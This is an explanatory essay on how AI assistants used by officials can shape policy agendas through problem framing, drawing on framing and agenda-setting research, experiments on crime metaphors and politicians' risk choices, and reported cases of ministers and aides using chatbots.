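# How AI Assistants Shape Policy Agendas Through Problem Framing

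## Framing, agenda setting and AI assistants: the basic concepts

An AI assistant is a conversational system that runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to produce text. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and some governments run their own. Officials use these assistants to explain public problems, summarise evidence and suggest options. Any explanation of a problem contains a view of what the problem is, and that view can affect which solutions people consider. Communication scholars and political scientists have studied this kind of influence for decades as framing and agenda setting, though mostly in newspapers, broadcasters, parties and lobby groups.

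In a city where more people are sleeping rough than a few years ago, a housing officer might describe a shortage of cheap homes, with rents rising faster than low wages and people who lose a tenancy unable to find another. A public health officer might describe a growing number of people with untreated addiction or mental illness whom local services do not reach. The first account points towards rent support and building homes, and the second towards treatment places and outreach workers. Both accounts could be entirely true, but an official who hears only one may never ask about the remedies that follow from the other.

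### Frames

The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) gave a standard definition in *Framing*. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a certain definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. Journalists picked out events such as civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as aggressors and commended US support for the other side. A text need not perform all four functions, and one sentence can perform several. The housing officer's account states no remedy, but a reader who accepts that high rents put people on the street can easily infer one.

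Entman defined salience as how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to its audience. Writers can raise it by placing a point prominently, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. They do not fully control it, because a reader with settled views may notice a passing remark or miss a point the writer stressed. Finding a frame in a text therefore does not prove that it changed anyone's thinking, and the same caution applies to studies that examine only AI assistants' answers. Entman gave omissions as much weight as inclusions, because people who know little about other explanations tend to respond to the one in front of them.

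Scholars have never agreed on a single definition of framing, as de Vreese and Lecheler note in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Theory*. One type, equivalence framing, means stating the same information in different words. Entman illustrates this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also comes to 200 on average. With this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number who would die (400 for certain, or a two-thirds chance of 600), only 22 percent did.

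Emphasis framing means stressing some true considerations over others. Entman cites a finding by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock about surveys on AIDS. A majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A critic can call the earlier swing from 72 to 22 percent a mistake, because the facts had not changed. That test doesn't work for the AIDS questions or the two accounts of rough sleeping, because each wording includes a consideration that the other omits. An assistant explaining a public problem is mostly doing emphasis framing, so there is usually no single correct response against which to measure its effect.

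### Agendas

Research on media agendas started with a comparison of news coverage and voters' concerns during the 1968 US presidential campaign. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) found that the problems voters thought most important were the ones that had received the most coverage. They argued that readers learn how much an issue matters from how much space it gets and where it appears. The political scientist Bernard Cohen had already argued that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but does very well at telling them what to think about.

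The 1972 result was a correlation, so editors might have been following their readers' worries. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) dealt with that objection by altering the newscasts participants watched. Viewers who saw more about a problem came to rate it as more important.

Researchers later moved from issues to their attributes, the aspects of an issue or a candidate that coverage highlights. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe this as a step towards the study of framing. In the example, researchers would first have asked whether homelessness makes the news, and later whether the coverage focuses on rents or on addiction. An official who asks an assistant about rough sleeping has already picked the issue, so the assistant probably has most of its influence over which attributes the official considers.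 The assistant can affect the choice of issue as well only if the question is very open, such as what the department should worry about next year.

Policy researchers study the agendas of governments, meaning the problems officials take up and the alternatives they consider. They commonly treat the recognition of problems, the development of proposals and the political climate as separate streams (explained in plain terms in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026). In *Agenda Democracy* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter defines an agenda broadly, as the subset of items to which public action or political activity is restricted. The items can be problems, solutions, voting options, methods or even vocabularies. He calls one kind of agenda the "shortlist of the possible". For example, once people accept that a carbon tax is politically impossible, whether or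 not that is true, they stop treating it as something to act on soon. An explicit rule or a diversion of attention can restrict an agenda, and the restriction can be certain or only probable. An AI assistant that mentions an option in one answer out of five would restrict the agenda probabilistically.

Carpenter accepts that some restriction is unavoidable, since nobody can attend to everything. The dispute is over who does the restricting. In a 1960 passage that Carpenter quotes, E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He argued that opponents can rarely agree on what the issues are, because whoever decides the issues also decides which conflicts take place. He saw the segregated American South as a regime that had kept race relations out of politics altogether.

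*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) named the practice of keeping issues off the agenda "nondecision-making", which it defined as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. A researcher who studies only a council's decisions will miss this practice, because an issue that never comes up leaves no vote to examine.

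Bachrach and Baratz's theory fits assistants only in part. They wrote about people and groups with conflicting values, and they reserved the word "power" for cases where one side gives way because it fears a sanction. An assistant threatens nobody, and its answer may omit an option that no one meant to exclude. In their terms, this would be influence at most. Still, the agenda can end up with much the same gap as when power is used. Entman gives an example from the United States before the Gulf War, when political elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. They publicly debated only two remedies, war soon or sanctions first with war likely later, and news coverage offered the same two.

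### Agenda effects and persuasion effects

An agenda effect changes which issues or options people consider, while a persuasion effect changes how they judge the ones already before them. Suppose a council official ranks rent support first, new hostels second and tougher policing third. She asks an assistant how to reduce rough sleeping, and the answer covers only hostels and policing. Because she is short of time, she recommends hostels. Her ranking hasn't changed, but rent support has dropped out of her consideration set, the options she weighs. It would have been a persuasion effect if the answer had covered all three and convinced her that hostels work best.

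Her recommendation is the same in both cases, but a survey of her opinions before and after would detect only the persuasion. Carpenter makes a similar distinction, since none of the kinds of agenda he lists involves a change in people's core preferences. By this standard, the disease experiment found a persuasion effect, because every participant saw both programmes, while the omission of negotiation with Iraq is an example of agenda setting. Persuasion and agenda setting can also occur together, as when a reader finds a new option and a strong argument for it in the same paragraph.

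### How an assistant arrives at one answer

A language model produces text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes how probable each possible next piece is, given all the text so far, and the software usually picks one of the likelier pieces partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers. Four things shape the probabilities most.

Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents, and it picks up the associations that are common there. If writers mostly discuss homelessness alongside housing costs, the model will tend to do so too. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on sample answers and on ratings that reward some answers over others. This stage strongly affects the model's tone, what it declines to do and how it handles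 contested subjects. It can also change what the model brings up. Peter and colleagues (2026) tracked a family of models through post-training and measured which topics gained or lost prominence.

The operator, meaning the company or department that deploys the assistant, usually adds instructions that the user does not see. A ministry might tell its assistant to answer briefly and keep to current policy. Operators may also connect the assistant to a search engine or a document store, and whatever it retrieves becomes part of the text the model works from. The user's input comes last and includes the wording of the question, any earlier conversation and any request about format.

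The length a user requests affects the content of an AI assistant's answer. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They set limits of between 50 and 1,000 words, or no limit, and ran each combination of model, question and length five times. They then checked the answers against a professional debater's list of the main arguments on each side. Every model asserted fewer of these arguments as the limit tightened, and even at 1,000 words none asserted more than 58.4 percent of them. An official who asks for a single paragraph therefore gets fewer arguments and lets the model choose which to leave out.

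Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan take their notion of salience from Entman. They point out that an answer can be accurate and mention both sides but still favour one through the space, position or confidence it gives each argument. Their method is narrower than a study of how problems are defined, because it deals only with arguments for and against fixed proposals. They did not test the effect on readers.

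No single person chooses the frame in this process. An official whose answer focuses on addiction and barely mentions rents will struggle to tell whether the cause was the training text, the post-training, a hidden instruction or her own phrasing.

### What sets an assistant apart from a newspaper or an adviser

A newspaper prints the same page for all its readers, so a minister, a campaigner or a rival editor can see what it stressed and object. A human adviser works in private, but the official knows who the adviser is, can ask where a view came from and probably hears from other advisers too. An assistant also answers in private and on request, but one model serves a very large number of people at once. If its usual account of rough sleeping stresses one cause, officials in many cities could receive versions of it without being able to see the pattern. How far this happens depends on how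 alike the answers are. Unlike newspaper readers, users can also ask immediately for another explanation.

Taddicken, Greussing and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Generative AI on Public Engagement and Information Dynamics*, describe generative AI systems as active intermediaries that select, frame and generate information. They mainly contrast these systems with search engines, which return a list of sources and leave the reader to compare them. A chatbot instead returns one fluent text that blends many inputs, often without clear signs of where each part came from or how certain it is. The user lets the chatbot judge what is relevant and can no longer see some of the checks readers have relied on, such as journalistic verification and peer review.

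### AI in agenda-setting theory

Agenda-setting scholars have only recently begun to fit AI into their theory, and they disagree about how much of it has to change. The most conservative use of AI is as a research tool. *Agenda-setting studies in public policy* (Baumgartner, Bevan and Sebők, 2026) traces the literature that grew out of the 1972 study and examines how automated classification and AI can help researchers measure agendas by coding large collections of political text.

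Others treat AI as something that sets agendas. The call for papers for a special issue of *Communication and Change*, *Revisiting Agenda-Setting Theory in the Age of AI* (2025), lists conversational agents and AI news anchors as "emerging agenda setters". Elishar and Ariel, in *Revisiting Agenda-Setting Theory in Hybrid Media Ecosystems*, argue that existing models only partly account for algorithms as gatekeepers. Camaj and colleagues propose a scheme that treats digital platforms as structural gatekeepers and AI systems with some autonomy as non-human agents. Their review of recent social media studies found that the research concentrated heavily on what users do and much less on how the platforms work.

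In the preprint *The Death of Policy Process Theories* (2026), Antoine Claude Lemor of the University of Sherbrooke argues that the main theories of policy making rest on five unstated premises about political information: that humans produce it, that identifiable gatekeepers filter it, that it reflects authentic public opinion, that people can tell it from noise, and that verifiable events anchor it. He argues that machine-written text undermines all five and that the theories are dying as a result. The argument is strongest for public debate, where an official may be unable to tell real letters from synthetic ones. It is weaker when an official uses an assistant and knows that a machine is answering. In that case, the doubtful premises are mainly human authorship and identifiable gatekeepers, and the older ideas about problem definition and alternatives still apply.

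A proposal by Spiro Kiousis and colleagues suits that situation better. In their essay *The agenda game*, summarised by the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications (2026), they argue that AI "troubles the core concept of the actor" and suggest studying humans and AI systems as combined entities. This seems about right for a policy memo, where the official picks the question and signs the result but much of the account of the problem may come from the model. The essay, like most of this recent work, is conceptual, and it leaves open how to measure what the human and the AI system each contribute.

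## How the definition of a problem narrows the choice of solutions

A definition of a public problem usually includes a cause, and the cause suggests which body should act. That body can offer only remedies within its powers and budget. An official who blames rough sleeping on high rents will probably turn to the housing department, which can build homes or subsidise rents but can't open a detoxification ward. Most of the possible remedies may drop out of consideration before anyone compares costs, even though no one has argued against them.

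### From cause to remedy

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989, reprint 2022), the political scientist Deborah Stone sorted explanations of public problems by whether somebody acted on purpose and whether they intended the result. This gives four types, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent.

In an accidental story, nobody acts on purpose or intends the harm, as when a flood leaves families without homes. Nobody is to blame, so the usual response is relief. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly causes the harm. The textbook mentions companies that chose higher profits over pollution control, and a landlord who evicts tenants to raise the rent would be a local equivalent. Penalties and regulation are the obvious remedies.

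Inadvertent causes are deliberate acts with unintended results. A ministry might cut benefits for people who miss appointments, hoping to push them towards work, and then find that some have lost their homes. The natural remedy is to change the rule. With a mechanical cause, somebody designs a system to produce a certain result, and machines or staff following orders run it. An example is a payment system that stops benefits whenever a form arrives late. Responsibility falls on whoever could redesign the system.

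Stone argued that people in politics compete over which type of causal story applies, because it determines who is blamed and who bears the costs. Tenants' groups will say that landlords acted deliberately, and landlords will point to interest rates. A causal story also gives somebody authority to fix the problem. If officials accept that untreated illness makes people homeless, health services gain a claim to the budget.

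In *The Politics of Problem Definition* (1994), David Rochefort and Roger Cobb treated cause as only one part of a definition, alongside how severe, widespread, new or urgent a problem seems, how close it comes to the audience's own lives, and what the public thinks of the people affected. Two officials may agree that addiction causes rough sleeping and still want different remedies, because one sees rough sleepers as patients and the other sees them as offenders. Rochefort and Cobb also counted the available solutions as part of the definition, so those solutions can influence how people define the problem. A council with no money for housing, for example, has a reason to prefer a definition it can afford to act on.

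The table shows four definitions of the same problem, a rise in rough sleeping. The entries are illustrative, and all four causes could contribute at once.

| Definition | Cause | Responsible body | Options raised | Options easily lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing supply | Too few cheap homes; rents rising faster than low wages | Housing ministry, planning authority | Social housing, rent support, changes to planning rules | Treatment places, faster benefit payments |
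| Public order | Weak control of camping and begging in public places | Police, council enforcement officers | Patrols, fines, orders to move on, clearing camps | Rent support, new homes, treatment places |
| Addiction and illness | Untreated addiction or mental illness | Health service | Treatment places, street outreach, supported housing | Rent support, general housebuilding, benefit reform |
| Benefit administration | Late payments, penalties and claims that people cannot complete | Benefits agency | Faster payments, fewer penalties, help with claims | New homes, treatment places, outreach |

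An option in the last column is unlikely to come up, but nothing rules it out. Some remedies also fit more than one definition. Housing First programmes, which offer people a permanent home without requiring them to stop using drugs or alcohol first, make sense as both housing and health policy. Such an option is more likely to survive a change of definition than one with a single rationale.

Choosing who is responsible for a problem probably rules out more solutions than naming its cause does. A police chief may blame rents for rough sleeping, but if the mayor asks the police for a plan, the plan will be about policing. Assigning responsibility can also end the discussion, as when a council traces rough sleeping to national benefit rules, decides that the problem is somebody else's and does nothing. Carol Bacchi goes further than Stone or Rochefort and Cobb, arguing that policies create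 the problems they claim to address.

### Definitions in the policy process

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon used nearly 250 interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy to examine how problem definitions and remedies become linked inside government. He distinguished conditions, which people put up with, from problems, which they think somebody should act on.

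Kingdon's account of transport for disabled people shows how much the choice of solution can depend on how a problem is categorised. Officials who saw a transport problem could solve it with subsidised taxis or a dial-a-ride service. Others saw a civil rights problem and wanted equal access to the buses and subways everybody else used, which required lifts and refitted vehicles and cost far more. People could agree on all the facts about how disabled people travelled and still favour different remedies.

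He also found that presidents, senior appointees and prominent members of Congress do most to decide which problems get attention. Specialists, including career civil servants, researchers and legislative staff, develop most of the alternatives, largely out of public view. Their proposals tend to survive if they are technically workable, fit the specialists' values and can withstand likely objections about cost or public support. Officials who ask an assistant for policy options are giving it part of this specialist work.

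An omission matters more when the chance to act is brief. Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a short period, perhaps after a crisis or an election, when action becomes possible. Officials then tend to use proposals that specialists have already prepared, because there is little time to develop new ones. If rent support is missing from the shortlist at that point, officials may not have another chance to adopt it for years.

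In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones linked the definition of an issue to the institutions that handle it. They used the term "policy image" for how people understand and discuss a policy, including whether they speak of it with approval or alarm. If most people regard an issue as technical, a small group of specialists can manage it with little interference. This was true of US nuclear power in the 1950s, when people associated it with cheap energy and progress. Critics later drew attention to accidents and waste, and took their case to courts, state governments and congressional committees where the industry had less support. These institutions then gave the critics more publicity. By the end of the 1970s, US utilities had stopped ordering new plants.

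Punctuated equilibrium, the theory built on this work, holds that policies stay stable for long periods and then change abruptly when outside attention breaks up the specialists' control. *Theories of the Policy Process* (Nowlin, 2011) reviews it alongside Kingdon's multiple streams as one of the field's main theories. Both theories rest heavily on case histories, in which several things change at once. During the 1970s, for example, nuclear construction costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed, so a historian can't say how many plants utilities would have ordered if nuclear power's image had stayed favourable.

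### A formula for agenda and persuasion effects

A short formula separates the two ways a frame can change a decision. S stands for the set of options being considered (the consideration set), which might include hostels and policing but not rent support.

P(option chosen | frame) = Σ P(S | frame) × P(option chosen | S)

The upright bar means "given", and the sum covers every set S that contains the option. P(S | frame) is the chance that the official weighs exactly the options in S. A frame that changes this probability has an agenda effect. P(option chosen | S) is the chance that she picks the option from that set, and a frame that changes it has a persuasion effect. Writing this term as P(option chosen | S, frame) would include persuasion explicitly.

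Suppose an official choosing among rent support, hostels and policing would pick rent support 60 percent of the time, hostels 30 percent and policing 10 percent. Without rent support, she would pick hostels 75 percent of the time and policing 25 percent, which keeps the same three-to-one ratio. Every answer she gets lists hostels and policing. Rent support also appears in 90 percent of the answers that define rough sleeping as a housing problem, but in only 20 percent of those that define it as a public order problem. These invented numbers give the following choices.

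| Frame | Rent support listed | Rent support chosen | Hostels chosen | Policing chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing supply | 90% | 54% | 34.5% | 11.5% |
| Public order | 20% | 12% | 66% | 22% |

The 12 percent is 0.2 × 0.6. Her favourite option now comes last, although her preferences are the same in both rows. If rent support were still on the list nine times in ten, the public-order answer would have to cut her chance of choosing it when listed from 60 percent to about 13 percent to get the same result by persuasion alone. Few single texts are that persuasive, and an answer can leave out an option without arguing against it.

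The example assumes that the official depends entirely on the list. If she thought of rent support herself in half the cases where the answer left it out, she would consider it 60 percent of the time and choose it 36 percent of the time under the public-order frame. The size of an agenda effect therefore depends on how much the reader already knows.

### Experiments with crime metaphors

Experiments can change the definition of a problem while keeping everything else the same. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were identical. Asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the beast group emphasised enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences,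 compared with 56 percent of the virus group. The others emphasised finding root causes or reforms such as better schools. Most participants underlined the statistics as the most influential part of the report, and only 15 underlined the metaphor.

Because participants wrote their own remedies, the beast metaphor might have brought policing to mind, or it might have made policing seem wiser to people who had also thought of schools. Another experiment in the same paper tested this by listing the options. After reading a version with just one metaphorical word, 178 people chose one of four areas to investigate: education, the economy, the police or prisons. Forty percent of those who read the beast version chose the police or prisons, compared with 22 percent of those who read the virus version. The metaphor therefore still had some influence when people could see every option.

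The list itself may have mattered more than the metaphor. In an earlier experiment by Thibodeau and Boroditsky that used the same report but open answers, 62 percent of all participants favoured enforcement. With the four areas listed, the figure was 30 percent. The comparison is loose because the question had also changed, from what to do to what to look into. Still, the drop suggests that many people didn't object to education or jobs as a response to crime but hadn't thought of them.

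The metaphor also had to come early. When the researchers moved it to the last sentence, the two groups chose much the same areas. Asking people for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" before they read a neutral report made no difference either. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that readers use an opening metaphor to interpret the information that follows. Their follow-up paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), found that metaphors influenced even people who couldn't remember which one they had read.

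Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect. They ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, and added a neutral version that called crime a problem. The first three experiments had between 252 and 259 participants, and the fourth had 1,026, enough for a good chance of detecting a small effect. Participants ranked five measures, and the researchers scored each person's top two from 0 (both reforms) to 2 (both enforcement). In the largest experiment, the average score was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral one.

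Two of the experiments also asked participants for a ranking before they read the text. Participants moved towards enforcement whichever version they read, from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch sample and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the American one. Reading about a crime wave therefore seems to have affected their preferences, even though the choice of metaphor did not. Their earlier preferences also predicted their later ones.

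Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the scoring was out of date. One of the five measures combined neighbourhood watch schemes with community outreach. Raters in 2011 had placed it nearer to enforcement, but new raters in 2014 placed it nearer to reform. After recategorising it, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that readers of the beast metaphor chose enforcement about 5 percentage points more often, both in the relevant part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and in a new experiment of their own. This evidence is fragile because the combined data showed the opposite pattern under the old category.

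Thibodeau and Boroditsky then avoided the ambiguous measure by offering 521 people only two choices, police patrols or education reform. Among people who read a description of crime as a beast, 61 percent chose patrols, compared with 53 percent of those who read about it as a virus. Republicans were 22 points more likely than Democrats to choose patrols, so party mattered far more than the metaphor. The researchers' 2011 paper had reported that the metaphor mattered more than party.

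Few researchers have retested the open-ended version, which is closer to an official starting a memo from a blank page. Christmann and Göhring (2016) did so with 115 German students and graduates in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. They reported a successful replication, but only with a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the expected direction, and only after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed both kinds of remedy equally. When they counted those answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

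When people choose from a list of options, a single metaphorical word probably shifts their choices by well under ten percentage points, and perhaps not at all. Steen and colleagues' failed replications provide little evidence about agenda effects, because all their participants saw the same five measures. A metaphor is also a much weaker treatment than a page that names a cause and the department responsible for it. Full problem definitions may therefore have larger effects, but the crime studies don't show that they do.

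### Experiments with politicians and officials

Policy professionals might resist framing better than students or online volunteers. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested this on staff of the World Bank and the Department for International Development, which ran UK aid at the time. Of the 5,872 people they invited, 2,878 answered at least part of the survey.

One question adapted Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem to an outbreak expected to infect 12,000 people. Staff chose between a treatment with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. Among those who read about lives saved, 22 percent chose the gamble, compared with 65 percent of those who read about deaths. This 43-point gap is close to the 50 points in the original study. The lives-saved wording didn't say that everyone else would die, so the two versions were not strictly equivalent,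 but Banuri and colleagues argue that this flaw should have made the gap smaller.

They also asked staff to interpret a small table of results. Some saw the numbers labeled as results from a skin cream trial, while others saw the same numbers labeled as results from a study of whether raising the minimum wage increased the incomes of the poorest 40 percent. Answering correctly required comparing proportions, and the obvious shortcuts led to the wrong answer. With the skin cream labels, 65 percent of staff answered correctly, but with the minimum wage labels only 45 percent did, which is worse than guessing.

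The minimum wage study was more complicated to describe, which may explain part of the gap but not why the errors varied with people's politics. Staff who most wanted equal incomes were about 6 percentage points less likely than those with neutral views to read the table correctly when it showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor. Staff who most favoured income differences were about 7 points less likely to do so when it showed a benefit. Views on income equality made no difference on the skin cream question.

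The results for elected politicians are similar, though less uniform. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that framing strongly affected their attitude to risk. About 155 of them answered the disease problem. According to Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* (2014), an early report on the project, the wording affected Canadian MPs more than it affected a comparison group of 515 Canadian citizens. Sheffer and Loewen's *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* found that gain and loss wordings also affected 440 local politicians in the United States.

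Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, tested Dutch MPs against prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people treat gains and losses. The MPs departed from strict calculation as the theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. Whether they saw an outcome as a loss seemed to depend more on votes than on policy. A minister may therefore respond very differently to "this option would mean 5,000 fewer homes" and "this option would lose us the suburban vote", even if both describe the same plan.

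Like the original disease experiment, almost all of this evidence concerns persuasion. Research on politicians' attention comes closer to an agenda effect. *Media effects on politicians* (Helfer, 2016) reports an experiment on how news coverage prompts individual MPs to act, and PoliSciData's *How Framing Steers What Politicians Pay Attention To* describes a study by Sevenans, Walgrave, Van Camp and Loewen on which framings draw politicians' attention. Both studies concern whether a politician takes up an issue, whereas the predictions in the table on rough sleeping concern which remedies an official will consider once the issue is already on her desk. Sheffer and colleagues did find that politicians stick more closely than other people to a policy presented as the status quo. If that holds for officials too, a new option would need more than a brief mention to compete with current practice.

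### Competition, credibility and expertise

Most framing experiments show each person one frame, but in public debate people usually hear several. In "Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies" (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman exposed adults and students to different mixtures of frames about two local disputes, one over urban growth and one over an extremist group's rally. Frames still influenced opinion when they competed, but their influence changed. A frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it, so repeating a weak argument did little to counter a strong one.

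Competition between frames probably weakens their power to persuade more than their effect on the agenda. If one adviser blames rents and another blames addiction, their arguments may cancel out, but the official has now heard of both rent support and treatment places. Two opposing frames usually give her a longer list of options than either one alone. But she has to hear the second frame before she writes the memo, and she may not hear it in a private exchange with one assistant.

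The effect of a frame also depends on the credibility of its source. Druckman's "On the Limits of Framing Effects" (2001) attributed the same arguments about government help for the poor either to Colin Powell, a former general, or to Jerry Springer, a talk-show host. The arguments changed opinions only when they were attributed to Powell. An official who distrusts an assistant may likewise discount its arguments, but her distrust protects her from missing a remedy it left out only if it leads her to consult other sources.

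Expertise offers limited protection against the effects of wording. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007) concluded from a questionnaire given to elected politicians that framing effects do not disappear with expertise. The working-paper version adds that the politicians seemed more rational than student subjects. The chapter *In a league of their own* compares Dutch local politicians with students and finds that both groups judge and decide in largely the same way. In Banuri and colleagues' survey, staff with economics degrees read the tables more accurately overall, but when the topic switched from skin cream to minimum wages, their accuracy fell about as much as everyone else's.

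Knowledge of a field should help more with agenda effects. A housing specialist will remember rent support when an answer omits it, but a generalist new to the department may not. The experiments on officials don't test this, because they give participants the options.

Talking to colleagues reduces some errors. Banuri and colleagues had 81 British aid economists answer the same questions alone in the morning and in pairs after lunch. Accuracy on the tables rose by 12 percent, although practice could explain some of that. The wording of the disease problem affected pairs as much as individuals. One partner can point out the correct answer on a table to the other, but there is no correct answer to a choice between a gamble and a certain result. Choosing between definitions of rough sleeping is more like the disease problem, but a partner with a different background could still add a missing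 option.

### Do interests choose the frames?

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still doubt that frames have much effect in real politics. On this view, people decide what they want first and then pick a definition that justifies it. Kingdon's own evidence supports this. Advocates of urban mass transit in the United States presented it first as a cure for traffic congestion, then as a way to reduce air pollution, and later as a way to save energy. Civil servants can do something similar. Banuri and colleagues write that policy professionals are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers, steering a meeting through its agenda and hiding debatable assumptions in footnotes.

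The objection does weaken evidence from observed policy decisions. If a government describes rough sleeping as disorder and then hires more police, the description may have had no effect, because the same ministers may have wanted both. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning frames to participants at random, but they don't show how often a frame changes the outcome when organised groups have already decided what they want. The effects are likely to be smaller in those cases, and larger on issues where officials have no firm view and few lobbyists are involved.

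Interests and frames can also work together. The transit advocates needed a definition that others would accept, and they changed it when the old one stopped winning support. In the nuclear case, a wealthy industry with powerful allies could not keep the image that suited it. An interest gives a group a reason to promote a definition, but the group still needs others to adopt it, including some with no stake in the outcome.

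An assistant complicates the sceptic's argument, because it can give an official a slanted definition that no interested party chose. Interests can still shape the definition through the operator's instructions or the official's own question. An official who already wants more patrols can ask how to reduce antisocial behaviour by people living on the street, and the answer will probably treat homelessness as a public order problem.

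## What officials ask assistants, and how their wording sets the frame

Nobody outside government can say how often officials ask slanted questions like the one about antisocial behaviour, because governments have published almost none of the prompts that officials type into assistants. The public record consists mainly of interviews, a few replies to information requests and newspaper stories about speeches. Researchers have therefore written prompts that officials might use and checked how closely the answers follow the wording.

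### What is on record about ministers and officials

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the weekly *Die Zeit* in December 2025 that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. He says he gives the assistant his unordered ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the result and tries again, usually four or five times. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, quotes the interview and follows up on it.

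By this account, the minister himself first defines the problem. How the assistant then groups his ideas, and which ones it adds, could affect what he sees as the main point and which options he considers.

AlgorithmWatch asked the ministry for Wildberger's prompts under freedom of information law. The ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister. Opposition MPs later described the use he had told *Die Zeit* about as private, which would make both his account and the ministry's reply technically true. But AlgorithmWatch finds it hard to see how a digital minister's structured thinking could be private rather than part of his job.

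In June 2026, *Die Zeit* reported that several speeches and opinion pieces under Wildberger's name appeared to be largely the work of AI. A ministry spokesman then confirmed that Wildberger uses AI "as a support tool", according to a news agency report carried by Bernama (2026). MPs from the left-wing party Die Linke asked whether he had used chatbots on official business. Germany's federal government referred them to its general remarks about AI as a working tool, without answering yes or no (Bundesregierung, 2026). It said that prompts are usually interim results of internal work and that it had no further information. It also does not collect data on how long the ministry's leadership spends with chatbots.

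The magazine *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary. The seven prompts included a request for podcasts he should appear on, a question about the definition of digital inclusion, and "Why is AI adoption so slow in the UK small and medium business community?" The government has since rejected broader information requests of this kind as "vexatious", and AlgorithmWatch found no comparable release in Germany or Switzerland.

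Seven questions from one minister are far too few to show how officials usually write, but the one about small businesses shows how an ordinary question can contain a frame. It presupposes that adoption is slow and that the slowness needs explaining. An answer will naturally list obstacles, such as cost or a lack of skills, and propose ways to remove them. The wording makes it easy to overlook firms that looked at the available tools and sensibly decided they had no use for them.

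For ordinary civil servants, we have usage figures but no prompts. In summer 2025, over 6,000 users were sending about 30,000 messages a week to Redbox, an assistant the UK government had built for its own staff. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot at no extra cost. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Cabinet Office is replacing Redbox with Google's Gemini and that the Ministry of Justice has agreed to give ChatGPT to 2,500 civil servants. Redbox already ran on commercial models, so the move probably changed the models less than it changed who writes the standing instructions that users don't see.

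The public rarely sees what officials ask assistants, but in November 2026 a passenger on a train to Cardiff photographed an aide to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, using ChatGPT on a speech for the Welsh Labour conference. The aide asked how to make it "a little more emotive" (Lloyd, *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*, 2026). Downing Street replied that the aide had wanted feedback on a finished draft, and that Burnham writes most of his own speeches (New Vision, *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work*, 2026). It also said that the speech he gave contained none of the chatbot's suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026).

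A request about tone can still prompt suggestions for new content. A Russian-language summary of the original newspaper story, Макс Консалтинг's *The Mail on Sunday* (2026), lists workers' clubs, choirs and social infrastructure among the things ChatGPT suggested mentioning. The speech was about the cost of living, and those examples would have made it partly about the loss of places where people meet. The summary adds that Burnham did talk about the effects of Margaret Thatcher's policies in the 1980s, but his draft may already have included that passage. Because the summary is a second-hand account of a disputed story, it can't show that the chatbot changed anything.

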